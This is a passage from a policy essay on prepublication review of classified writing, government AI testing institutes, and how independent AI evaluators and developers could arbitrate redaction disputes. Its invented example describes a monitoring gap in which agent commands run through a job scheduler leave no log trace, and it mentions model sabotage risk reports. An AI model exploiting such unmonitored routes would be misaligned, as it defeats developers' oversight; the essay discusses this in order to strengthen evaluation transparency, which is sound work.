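The main rules for private writing are in the 2024 directive, the Department of Defense's *Directive-type Memorandum 24-005* (2024) and the CIA's *Agency Prepublication Review of Certain Material Prepared for Public Dissemination* (2010). The CIA replaced its 2010 regulation with a similar one in 2011, and the 2024 directive now also applies to the agency. The Department of War's *Directive-Type Memorandums* list gave the Defense Department's memorandum an expiry date of 8 November 2026, so authors should check for a replacement.

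| | Defense Department | Intelligence agencies | CIA regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to submit | Writing that contains official department information and relates to national security, or that a nondisclosure agreement covers | Writing that an informed clearance holder might reasonably think contains or derives from classified intelligence | Anything on the CIA, intelligence, or subjects on which the author had classified access |
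| What reviewers may remove | Classified and legally protected information, plus anything else that poses an "identifiable and describable risk to national security" | Classified information. They may also ask authors to remove other legally restricted information | From former staff, classified information. From current staff, also anything that could hurt their work, the agency or foreign relations |
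| Time | Submit reports 15 business days ahead, technical papers 20, books 120 | Target of 30 business days, or 90 days for long works | Generally 30 days, longer for complex works |
| Appeal | Within 60 days, with no deadline for an answer | Within 60 business days, with a target of 30 for the answer | Within 30 days, with a target of 30 for the answer |

Authors must meet the deadlines for appeals, but the agencies' own times for reviewing and answering are only targets. The Defense Department warns that silence doesn't count as clearance, and the CIA says on its current page only that manuscripts take "from days to months". However, if a Defense Department office needs more than 120 business days, a colonel or an equivalent official must explain why in writing. Past 180 days, a general or senior executive must approve the extension, and past 240, the office must justify the delay to the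 official who oversees the whole process.

The Defense Department also distinguishes changes it requires from changes it recommends, which can cover unclassified information. Authors may ignore the recommendations, but they then lose the department's promise not to take action against them if someone later finds classified information in the text. This puts pressure on authors to accept the recommended changes.

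Its appeal procedure is worse, because the author has to show that the government has already acknowledged, released or declassified the information. Without that evidence, there is no further review. A historian can meet this requirement with an old press release, but an evaluator who has just measured something new has no earlier release to cite. Even if she thinks the information was never secret, the procedure gives her no way to argue that. She can rewrite the passage and resubmit it, or go to court after the department rejects her appeal.

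The intelligence directive gives authors stronger formal protections. Reviews must be "free from political or policy bias", a different official must hear any appeal, and agencies must record a reason for every decision. If a review takes more than 30 business days, the agency must tell the author why and send an update every four weeks. But under the directive, nobody can enforce these rules in court.

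### What the courts have allowed

After Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969, he planned a book about the agency, and the government asked a court to enforce his secrecy agreement. Marchetti argued that this was prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which the Supreme Court had refused to allow against newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971. In 1972, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit enforced the agreement, but only for classified information that wasn't already public. It said the CIA should respond to a submitted manuscript within 30 days. An author could challenge a refusal in court, but judges would not review whether the information deserved to be classified.

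Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the agency's conduct in the last days of South Vietnam without first submitting it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government didn't claim that the book contained classified information, but argued that Snepp had broken his agreement and the agency's trust. Snepp argued that he had revealed no secrets and that the agreement violated his right to free speech. In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled without hearing oral argument that the government could take all his profits from the book, with three justices dissenting. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)* quotes the Court's view that skipping review in itself "impairs the CIA's ability to perform its statutory duties".

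After *Snepp*, the government can punish an author who skips a required review, even if the text is harmless. The argument is that an author can't always tell what is harmless, because a foreign intelligence service may be able to combine a dull detail with something the author has never seen.

Ralph McGehee submitted an article accusing the CIA of deceiving the public, and the agency cut parts of it as classified. McGehee argued that the review system was unconstitutional and that the passages weren't properly classified. In 1983, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC rejected both arguments. But it went further than the Fourth Circuit had in 1972 by requiring judges to satisfy themselves that the agency had good reason to classify the deleted passages. The agency had to explain with reasonable specificity how the deleted words were connected to the harm it claimed, though judges still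 had to defer to its expertise.

The broadest challenge came in 2019, when five former intelligence and military employees sued the CIA, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). They argued that the rules didn't tell authors clearly what to submit, gave officials too much discretion and lacked the safeguards the Constitution requires of censors. The agencies asked the court to dismiss the case and disputed the plaintiffs' right to sue.

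In *Edgar v. Haines* (Niemeyer, 2021), a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel sided with the agencies. The court accepted that the plaintiffs could sue because, as the Free Speech Center at MTSU explains, they had censored themselves. But it found the rules a reasonable way to protect national security and clear enough for authors to follow. Judge Niemeyer compared the system to a funnel, in which agencies take in a broad range of texts but remove only the few passages that contain sensitive information. On 23 May 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Edgar v. Haines* page.

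### More manuscripts and slower reviews

The funnel is easier to defend if it lets most text through quickly. The plaintiffs' complaint, *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* (Edgar, Immerman and colleagues, 2019), draws on official records to show how much the CIA's workload has grown:

| | Then | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the CIA in a year | 43 (1977) | More than 8,400 (2015) |
| Pages reviewed in a year | About 1,000 (mid-1970s) | 150,000 (2014) |
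| Review time | 13 days on average (1983) | Over a year projected for a book |

The projection for books comes from a draft report by the CIA's inspector general, who wrote that the review board was struggling to be timely and, to some extent, thorough. So the board may be missing secrets even in slow reviews.

Some authors get faster reviews. The Intercept (2019) reports that the review of Hillary Clinton's memoir took seven weeks and that the review of former FBI director James Comey's took eight. Emails released under the Freedom of Information Act showed senior officials pressing reviewers to hurry. In 2012, the CIA opened an internal investigation into whether reviewers were suppressing criticism of the agency. Former officials who criticised the CIA's torture of prisoners had complained of heavy redactions, while supporters of the same policy published similar information.

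The plaintiffs' allegations about their own experiences are quite specific, but no court has tested them. Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked at ODNI, waited about six months for a decision on his history of the CIA. He appealed and then published roughly 80 per cent of what the agencies had first cut. If that is typical, agencies initially cut far too much, but this is one book, and its author chose to sue. Melvin Goodman waited 11 months for a decision on his book about being a CIA whistleblower. He believed every change was meant to spare the agency embarrassment, which the CIA's regulation doesn't allow as the sole reason for a refusal.

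Timothy Edgar, also formerly at ODNI, disagreed with some cuts to his book on surveillance but didn't appeal. He didn't want to delay publication, and he wanted to stay on good terms with the reviewers because he expected to need them again. METR gave a similar reason for being cautious about contesting companies' redactions.

### John Bolton's book

John Bolton was President Trump's national security adviser until September 2019. That December, he submitted a memoir, *The Room Where It Happened*, to the National Security Council (NSC) for review. The book was highly critical of Trump. Ellen Knight, the career official in charge of the review, found a good deal of classified information in it. Over the next four months, she and Bolton went through the text and he rewrote it. She concluded that no classified information remained, and on 27 April 2020 she told him she had no more changes.

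Bolton still needed a letter clearing the book, which he never received. In May, Michael Ellis, a political appointee at the NSC, began a second review and concluded that the manuscript still contained classified information. Bolton's publisher went ahead anyway. On 16 June, a week before the book came out, the government sued to stop publication and to claim Bolton's earnings.

That September, Knight's lawyer told the court that political appointees had taken over a process that should have been apolitical. By Knight's account, Ellis had no training in prepublication review, and government lawyers pressed Knight for days to sign a statement supporting the lawsuit, which she refused to do.

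The government said that Robert O'Brien, Bolton's successor, asked for another review because he had read the manuscript and worried that it still contained secrets. Several senior intelligence officials backed Ellis's conclusion in statements to the court. The government also pointed out that Bolton had agreed to wait for written clearance but hadn't done so.

Judge Royce Lamberth refused to stop Bolton's book because copies were already across the country. But after reading the disputed passages in private, he wrote that Bolton had likely endangered national security. The Justice Department dropped the case in June 2021, under President Biden. No court decided which of the two reviewers was right.

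Both sides may have had a point. Knight could have missed a secret that someone with different access recognised. The White House could also have looked harder because it disliked the book. A delay until after the November election would have suited it whatever the second review found. Trump had already said he considered every conversation with him highly classified, which would have covered most of the memoir.

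The case shows a weakness in any system that relies on a single honest reviewer. Knight seems to have done her job well, but her superiors ordered another review. An AI company's managers could do the same after their security staff clear an unwelcome report. A contract has to allow second reviews, because people do find leaks late, but it can require whoever reopens the review to identify the passage and the harm, keep the first reviewer's conclusion on file, and leave the decision to someone who doesn't work for the people the report criticises.

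### Reform proposals and the replies

The Edgar plaintiffs wanted review to cover only people entrusted with the most closely held secrets, and only texts reasonably likely to contain them. They also asked for firm deadlines, written explanations and a quick decision by a judge. At the Supreme Court, the ACLU's *Reply to Brief in Opposition* (2022) argued that *Snepp* conflicts with the Court's other free-speech decisions, including *Freedman*, a 1965 case about film censorship. *Freedman* required the censor to go to court promptly and justify a ban, whereas under prepublication review the author has to sue.

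The main argument against narrower submission rules is that authors are bad judges of what to submit. Niemeyer quotes *Snepp* on the agency's "broader understanding of what may expose classified information". This is a good reason to make authors submit texts, but not for an agency to take a year to read them or leave its cuts unexplained. Strict rules can also work against secrecy. The Brennan Center for Justice notes that some authors give up on review and publish without it, which makes accidental leaks more likely. Others turn down government jobs because the duty to submit lasts for life.

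Some of the proposals have become policy. In 2017, the congressional intelligence committees gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to write rules for all the agencies, but the directive did not appear until July 2024. Just Security's *The ODNI’s New and Disappointing Prepublication Review Process* credits the directive with a few procedural improvements but considers it a missed opportunity overall.

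I think the proposal about judges matters most. Every other protection depends on officials following their own rules, and the Bolton case shows what can happen when senior people have a stake in the outcome. Requiring the agency to go to court within, say, 30 days of refusing a passage would be expensive, and judges know less about intelligence than the agencies do. But the agency would bear the expense, so it would probably go to court only over the passages that matter.

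### What CAISI and the UK institute publish

Government institutes decide what to publish about their own tests, so they don't need to review an outsider's manuscript. The UK institute said in its 2024 statement of approach that it would keep details of its methods confidential so that developers couldn't game the tests, and that it would publish selected results without proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

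The *Fourth progress report* of the AI Safety Institute, since renamed, announced the institute's first published evaluation results, from tests of publicly available models in April 2024. The institute named the models after colours, so readers could learn what such models were capable of but not which company made each one. It later published a trends report based on tests of more than 30 models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*. Such reports help governments plan but give companies little reason to fix particular models.

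The US centre, CAISI, is part of NIST in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, published the same year, set out plans for the UK and US institutes to test models jointly and share access. The two institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which shows that government institutes can name the models they test before release.

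Other findings go only to the developer or reach the public through the developer, as CAISI's discovery of the ChatGPT Agent flaws did. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with both companies as voluntary and says the work is meant to inform governments and help developers improve their security. It doesn't list informing the public as a purpose. By contrast, in September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, under its own name. It didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download those models. The difference may have a technical explanation, since developers need to fix open flaws privately before the public learns of them. But the US government was also franker about a foreign competitor than about companies whose cooperation it needed.

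Within each government, the final decision rests with the institute and the department above it. The developers' power to block publication is much less clear. NIST's announcement of the 2024 agreements covered access, research and feedback to the companies, but not who approves findings for publication. A company in a voluntary arrangement also doesn't need a formal approval right, because it can decline to share its next model. Each institute should release the clause on publishing findings, even if the rest of the agreement stays private.

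Secrecy may grow as this testing moves closer to national security work. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the institutes on both sides of the Atlantic have shifted from "safety" towards "security", and warns about the effect on the usual expectations of debate, disclosure and oversight. DW reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme that lets the US government see a new model up to 30 days before the developer's trusted partners get it. Defense Department clearance for a technical paper takes 20 business days, or four weeks. An evaluator who found a problem on the third day of a 30-day window could easily get clearance too late to warn anyone before the release.

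### The block on the UK institute's early access

In late September 2026, the White House asked the largest US developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving new models to the UK institute before release. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the administration said the United States should test the models first because their developers were American. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a firmer instruction to withhold the models until US authorities had judged them secure.

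The companies reportedly didn't object. Anthropic withheld its new model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute's pre-release tests and, according to Bloomberg, didn't tell the institute why.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment, according to the Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters report, so the explanation comes from the British side. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives were able to talk.

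The UK had no right to the models, so it had nothing to appeal. An author in prepublication review at least has a text, a reviewer and a target date. The testing institute had to rely on a minister with good contacts, and another minister might not have succeeded. Asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on someone else's technology. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on the testing institute beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

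That seems too pessimistic, since the institute can still test models after release, and its staff's expertise is useful to developers too. But a test after release can't delay a launch. The institute could make another block easier to notice by publishing whether it had access to each major model before release, and for how many days. Publishing this wouldn't reveal anything about the models.

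## Settling disputes over what may be released

An evaluator and a developer may still disagree about a passage after discussing every request carefully. Under most contracts, the developer then decides if it has an approval right, and the evaluator decides if the developer has only a notice right. The alternative is to let an independent arbiter decide.

Governments and regulators already have several ways to settle arguments about secrets:

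| Who decides | What they decide | Access to the secret | Power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US panel of senior officials from several agencies | Whether another agency must declassify a document | Full text | Final decision | Often many years |
| The oversight board of Huawei's British test laboratory | What to tell the government and the public about the laboratory's work | Through the laboratory's staff | Advice | One report a year |
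| Staff at the European Medicines Agency | What a company may black out in a trial report | Full text | Accept or reject each proposal | Before a fixed publication date |
| A judge | Whether the government may keep a passage secret | Full text, read in private | Binding order | Days in an emergency, otherwise often years |

### Overruling the agency that holds the secret

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) hears appeals from people whose requests to declassify a document a US agency has refused. According to the US National Archives (NARA), six offices each appoint a senior official to the panel: NARA, the National Security Advisor, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the departments of State, Defense and Justice.

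The panel has often decided against the agency, even though most of its members work for organisations with secrets of their own. By the end of fiscal year 2015, it had reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). The panel decides by majority vote, so an agency can't block the release of its own information with its vote alone.

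Its later decisions increasingly went against the people appealing. The 2017 figures come from Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) and the rest from ISCAP (2019). The percentages are shares of documents.

| Fiscal year | Appeals decided | Released in full | Released in part | Refusal upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50 | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 2018 | 37 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
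| 2019 | 24 | 25% | 28% | 47% |

A few large appeals could account for much of this change. FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* notes that the panel had also upheld 36 per cent of refusals among its first 1,195 documents, so 2017 may have been the unusual year. The figures don't measure how often agencies are wrong in general, because people tend to appeal the refusals they think they can overturn.

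The panel's main weakness is that it is slow. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019. At the 2019 rate of 24 decisions a year, clearing that backlog would take more than 53 years even without new appeals. In August 2026, the panel released 38 documents from the files of one of J. Edgar Hoover's assistant directors, according to *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*, a page from ISOO, the US office that oversees classification. The appeal's number, 2008-026, suggests that it had waited about 18 years. The agency keeps the information secret during the wait, so it benefits from the delay even if it eventually loses. ISOO (2026) also issued new appeal procedures in August, but it is too early to judge their effect.

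Agencies can also keep using arguments that have failed. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) recommends requiring agencies to treat the panel's decisions as precedents and having the oversight office publish guidance that explains the reasoning. An AI arbiter could do the same with short rulings that leave out the secret itself. If one ruling found that a coverage range was safe to publish, the next developer would have to explain why its case was different.

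### Critical findings from a laboratory that Huawei owned

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the Chinese company's equipment for risks to British networks. Huawei indirectly owned the centre, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). Huawei also funded it, but security experts independent of Huawei staffed it, and the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre chaired its oversight board (Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*).

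The board published its own conclusions each year, which makes it a useful test of whether a company can own a laboratory without controlling what the public learns from it. It didn't rule on individual redactions.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's early conclusions were favourable to Huawei. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, the board found that any risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. It also relied on an Ernst & Young audit, which found that the laboratory's controls supported its independence. For 2017–18, the board advised the National Security Adviser that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks had been mitigated (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*). In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report*, the board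 also doubted whether the risks could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term. Huawei publicly welcomed one of the critical reports and thanked the board for its feedback.

So a company's money doesn't have to prevent criticism, at least if someone else controls the conclusions. But Huawei had a strong reason to tolerate the arrangement, because the board advised a government that could restrict its business in Britain. AI developers can usually sell a model regardless of what an outside evaluator thinks of it, so a similar board at an AI company would be weaker unless a regulator or large customers cared about its reports. It would also have to publish more than once a year, because developers replace their models faster than that.

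### Drug companies' proposed redactions

The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) work is closer to what an AI arbiter would do every week. It publishes clinical trial reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. A company can propose blacking out commercially confidential information, and the agency decides whether to accept.

The company has to justify each redaction it proposes. According to LexBlog, the company should identify specific words or figures, say which of the policy's exceptions applies, and explain what is innovative about the information. The agency presumes that most clinical information in these reports isn't confidential. It won't accept redactions of whole paragraphs or pages, or of anything already public, according to Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's Policy on the Proactive Publication of Clinical Data*.

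Companies lose most of these disputes. Citeline's *EMA Rejects 76% Of Requests To Label Info In Clinical Reports* says that much of the information was already public. According to Quigley's *Transparency on Clinical Data*, the agency published documents from 46 procedures for Covid-19 medicines in 2022. Companies proposed confidentiality redactions in seven of them and had some accepted in three. The accepted redactions amounted to 0.01 per cent.

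These figures suggest that an arbiter who demands specific reasons might get few requests to withhold information. AI developers would probably make more requests than drug companies, since a report on a company's monitoring contains more secrets than a report on a drug trial. But the high rejection rate shows why someone other than the company should check its claims.

The drug industry's trade body, EFPIA, suggested that the agency review confidentiality redactions only when someone requests the document. The agency would then avoid reviewing redactions in reports that nobody requests. However, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides anything worth requesting, and readers of an AI report might need the redactions reviewed before the model launches.

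Strict review can also encourage companies to write less down. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports a senior Janssen official's advice that the safest way to keep confidential information from being published is to leave it out of the report. An AI developer could similarly show evaluators less if it expected to lose every dispute. The access terms therefore have to specify what evidence the evaluator gets, and an arbiter has to accept the developer's valid objections.

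### Judges and cryptographers

Judges can read disputed passages in private, as Judge Lamberth did with John Bolton's memoir. They don't depend on either side for future work, and their orders are binding. Courts can act within days when publication is imminent, but a challenge to the prepublication review system lasted from 2019 to 2022 and failed. A small nonprofit would struggle to pay for a case like that against an AI company.

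Judges tend to defer to officials on national security because they know less about it. They would have less reason to defer to a developer whose product the report criticises. An AI arbiter could still follow the McGehee rule by requiring a specific link between the deleted words and the claimed harm.

US cryptographers considered a gentler arrangement in 1981, after several clashes with the government. In the late 1970s, a National Security Agency employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law (National Academies, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996). When the cryptographer George Davida tried to patent an invention, he received a letter invoking a 1951 secrecy law and threatening him with penalties if he disclosed the invention's principles to anyone but federal agents (National Academies, *Scientific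 Communication and National Security*, 1982).

Under the 1981 proposal, researchers would voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements. Authors who weren't persuaded could still publish. The NSA could have pointed out a danger that an academic couldn't see, but it wouldn't have had a veto. However, an author who remembered Davida's letter might not have felt free to refuse, because the government still had its legal powers. An AI evaluator who depends on the developer for future access is in a similar position, so calling a review voluntary doesn't protect its independence.

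### Who appoints and pays the arbiter

The evaluator and developer should choose an arbiter together before testing starts. If they wait until a dispute arises, each will look for someone likely to take its side.

An arbiter who depends on repeat business may still favour the developer, because a large developer will have many more disputes than any one evaluator. A standing list of arbiters with fixed terms would help, especially if a third party assigned the cases in rotation. The developer could pay a flat fee in advance, so that the arbiter earned the same whatever the decision. Evaluators could contribute too, but a small nonprofit would find an equal share much harder to afford than a company worth hundreds of billions.

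A government could appoint the arbiters instead. It can vet them for access to dangerous information and doesn't need the developer's money. However, government institutes often depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, and officials may have their own reasons for withholding a finding. Government arbiters make the most sense for chemical, biological and national security findings, which few other people are qualified to read.

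### The leak risk of one more reader

Adding an arbiter gives one more person the chance to leak a secret, and developers can object to that. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5.9 per cent with six evaluators and 6.8 per cent with an arbiter added. That increase is small compared with the risk the developer accepted when it let the evaluators in, and many of its own employees probably know the secret too.

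The objection is stronger if one arbiter serves several developers, because a spy or competitor could then get secrets from all of them through one person. A developer can reduce this risk by having the arbiter read only the contested passages and the evidence behind them, on the developer's device and premises. The arbiter could leave all notes there and keep secret details out of the ruling.

The arbiter needs to read the disputed passage, even though withholding secret material would be safer. An arbiter who had to rely on the developer's description could not settle a dispute about whether that description is honest. ISCAP, the EMA and judges all have access to the full text for this reason.

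### Proof, power and missed deadlines

In the Defense Department's appeal procedure, the author has to show that the government has already released the information. The EMA puts the burden on the company. For AI evaluations, the developer should have to make the case for withholding, because it knows its own systems much better than the evaluator, who can't prove that a passage is harmless in every circumstance. One argument for putting the burden on the evaluator is that a mistaken refusal can be corrected later, but a mistaken release is permanent. The developer should still have the burden, with a lower standard of proof when the possible harm is greater. A plausible account of an attack might be enough to withhold instructions for evading a monitor. For a training compute figure, the developer should show what a competitor would do with it.

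Advisory decisions are easier for developers to accept, and an arbiter's mistake can't force the release of a dangerous detail. Advice can still be influential, as it was with the H5N1 board, particularly if the evaluator is allowed to publish it. But a developer will ignore the advice if it fears releasing the finding more than the bad press from withholding it. A binding decision solves this problem, although some developers might refuse to sign a contract that requires one. One compromise is to make the decision binding after a few days, during which the losing side can ask a court to intervene.

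The contract must also specify what happens if nobody decides in time. Keeping the text secret by default would reward the developer for delaying. Automatic publication gives the developer a reason to hurry, but it could expose a genuine secret if, for example, the arbiter falls ill. Software researchers' disclosure deadlines show that automatic publication can work, but for an AI evaluation it needs an exception for serious harm and a substitute arbiter.

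### An illustrative 30-day timetable

The following timetable is invented, and the two sides could shorten it for a model about to launch:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends the developer a draft |
| 10 | The developer returns itemised requests, each with a reason |
| 15 | The two sides send any items they still dispute to the arbiter |
| 25 | The arbiter decides and gives reasons |
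| 30 | The evaluator publishes, including any undecided items, unless the developer has shown that an item would cause serious harm |

The five days after the decision give the losing side time to go to court. On day 15, the evaluator should be free to publish everything that is not in dispute. That would normally include item (h), the conclusion that the developer's risk claim is unsupported, because it contains no protected information. Without this rule, the developer could delay publication of that conclusion by disputing a number in an appendix.

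Suppose that the developer in the invented example disputes items (e), (f) and (g).

Item (e) is an unrepaired flaw in the developer's monitoring. The developer wants to delete both the description of the flaw and the sentence saying that a serious flaw exists. The evaluator agrees to withhold the description but not the sentence. The arbiter reads both and asks the developer who could use the sentence, and how. The developer says it would encourage intruders to look for the flaw. The arbiter finds this too weak, since intruders look for flaws anyway, and lets the evaluator publish the sentence on day 30. The description stays out until the developer repairs the flaw, and the arbiter sets a date to check whether the repair is done.

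Item (f) is the share of agent activity that the developer monitors. The evaluator measured 60 per cent and offers to publish "50 to 75 per cent", but the developer will accept only "most activity". The arbiter sees from the breakdown that two teams account for nearly all the gaps in monitoring, which is a good reason to keep the breakdown secret. The arbiter still allows the range, because it doesn't identify the teams and because "most" could also mean 99 per cent, so readers couldn't tell that the developer's claim had failed.

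Item (g) is the training compute figure, which the developer supplied. The evaluator wants to include it so that readers can compare the model with others. The developer shows that a competitor could use it to estimate the cost of a training run and adjust its plans. No conclusion in the report depends on the figure, so the arbiter sides with the developer and the evaluator removes it.

Suppose the arbiter misses day 25 and there is no substitute. The range for (f) still comes out on day 30. The description in (e) stays secret if the developer has explained the harm in writing. But the compute figure also comes out, because losing a commercial advantage probably isn't "serious harm", even though the developer had the better argument. The contract could fix this by letting the developer withhold any trade secrets it supplied until a substitute arbiter decides. That exception should exclude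 anything the evaluator measured, because otherwise the developer could use the exception to delay nearly every unwelcome result.

### Who could do the job now

Some existing AI arrangements do part of an arbiter's work. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements include protocols for disputes, but Apollo's and Transluce's descriptions don't make clear who makes the final decision on a redaction. The board committee that receives Transluce's complete findings, the independent reviewers in the STREAM standard and the international body proposed in October's open letter all give someone else access to information, but none has the power to release an evaluator's finding over the developer's objection.

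California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither creates a body to settle publication disputes.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first law, which gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks. These organisations must reach their conclusions free of the assessed company's control, and their payment can't depend on the results. Developers don't have to hire one, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary. The organisations must report each year on their own methods, funding and governance, and explain any redactions in those reports. The law doesn't give them or the agency power over a developer's redactions in an evaluation report. GovBuddy's summary mentions a California AI Standards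 and Safety Commission, but the signed text doesn't create one.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary embedded assessment would probably fall outside it. Auditors must give the audited company a report that notes any important gaps in their evidence or access, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The agency can investigate misconduct by auditors and remove them from the registry, but it gets no power to investigate a company for blocking a report.

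An earlier draft of California AB 1405 would have required auditors to get the company's written permission before disclosing its confidential information, with exceptions such as subpoenas and official inquiries (AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*). The signed law omits this requirement, so disclosure still depends on the contract.

A contract could name as arbiter an organisation designated under SB 813, since the state would already have considered its expertise and independence. The evaluator would still need to check whether that organisation competes for the same work or hopes to win the developer as a client. AB 1405 bars auditors from assigning anyone to audit work in which that person had a major role at the audited company in the previous 12 months. A contract could apply a similar rule to arbiters and extend it to anyone who had recently worked for the evaluator.

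## Publishing with redactions the reader can weigh

Even with a fair arbiter, some passages will stay out of the published report, so readers will have to judge an incomplete text. They can do this fairly well if someone who has seen the missing material is allowed to tell them enough about it.

### From a black mark to a deposited copy

A black mark with no explanation is the weakest way to show a redaction. Readers can see where something is missing and roughly how much, but they can't tell whether it was a server's password or an embarrassing score.

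Adding a category and a reason to a redaction helps readers weigh it. With a note such as "exact figure withheld until the developer closes the gaps (security)", readers can consider whether the reason fits the passage and know when to expect the figure. Such notes give little away. For example, after METR published its GPT-5 report in 2025, Lucas Sato, who works there, listed the redactions in a forum comment: details of a checklist of assumptions about the model, some longer extracts from its reasoning, and some context about an interim report. That list would probably be of little use to a competitor.

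A redaction's category doesn't show whether the missing passage was important, because a genuine trade secret may also be the main evidence for a safety claim. The evaluator can say in a redaction statement whether the removed material matters to the conclusions, as Apollo's terms with OpenAI allow it to do.

The evaluator who writes that statement also agreed to the redactions and may want to be invited back. A second evaluator with less at stake can check the statement by reading both the full and redacted versions.

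Depositing the full text with a public body is stronger still, because a regulator can step in if the developer's public account is false. This works only if someone at that body reads the text.

### "No additional redacted information"

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack described some of OpenAI's redactions and added that there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". They had written the unredacted draft and knew what was missing, so a reader who trusts them can be confident that no decisive passage was removed without mention.

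But the assurance rests entirely on their judgement, and its wording limits what it covers. "Additional" leaves out the redactions they had already described, some of which may have been important. "Redacted" covers only what OpenAI removed, so it leaves out records that OpenAI never showed them, events outside the scope it set, and the edits to emphasis and tone that they made after its feedback.

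Readers can't tell what counted as "important." Ten missing details could each be unimportant but together change a reader's impression. "Our conclusions" covers only those in the published text, so an evaluator who dropped a conclusion because the developer had removed the evidence for it could still sign this sentence. A company that uses OpenAI's agents might also care about a detail that had no bearing on the investigators' conclusions.

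Nothing suggests that the investigators used the wording to hide anything. But an evaluator can write a statement that lets less through, by counting the requests and accounting for changed conclusions. For the invented release package, it might read:

> The developer made five requests. We agreed to give its monitoring coverage as a range until it closes the gaps, to delete one figure that it considers a trade secret, and to mention a monitor we had overlooked. We refused to soften one conclusion or to move it out of the summary. We are also withholding the description of a monitoring flaw until the developer repairs it. The exact coverage and the flaw are evidence for our conclusion that the risk claim is unsupported, but the deleted figure is not evidence for any conclusion. We did not drop or weaken any conclusion because of a removal. The developer did not show us monitoring logs from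 before 1 February.

A developer probably won't want its refused redaction requests published, so the developer and the evaluator should agree before the test on how the report will disclose them.

### One redaction that works and one that doesn't

Here are two items from the package, each before and after a redaction. The wording is invented, like the rest of the package:

| Item | Before | After |
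|---|---|---|
| (e) Flaw in the developer's monitoring | "An agent that runs a command through the job scheduler leaves no trace in the monitoring log. The monitor recorded none of our 20 attempts, so the risk claim is unsupported." | "An agent that runs a command [method withheld until repair: security] leaves no trace in the monitoring log. The monitor recorded none of our 20 attempts, so the risk claim is unsupported." |
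| (f) Share of agent activity monitored | "The risk claim assumes that the developer monitors at least 95 per cent of agent activity. We measured 60 per cent, so the claim is unsupported." | "The risk claim assumes that the developer monitors at least 95 per cent of agent activity. We measured [withheld: security]." |

Both redactions remove only a few words, for the same stated reason. The redaction in item (e) hides the method but leaves the result, while the one in item (f) hides the result itself. Every remaining word in item (f) is true, but many readers would guess that a developer with a product on sale had passed.

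An evaluator can test a redaction by checking whether the redacted text would still be true if the result had been the opposite. The redacted text of (e) would be false if the monitor had recorded all 20 attempts. But the redacted text of (f) would be just as accurate if the figure were 99 per cent, so the redaction has removed the finding, and giving a range in place of the figure would fix this.

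### METR as the second reader

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read both the complete report and the version Anthropic planned to publish, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the redactions.

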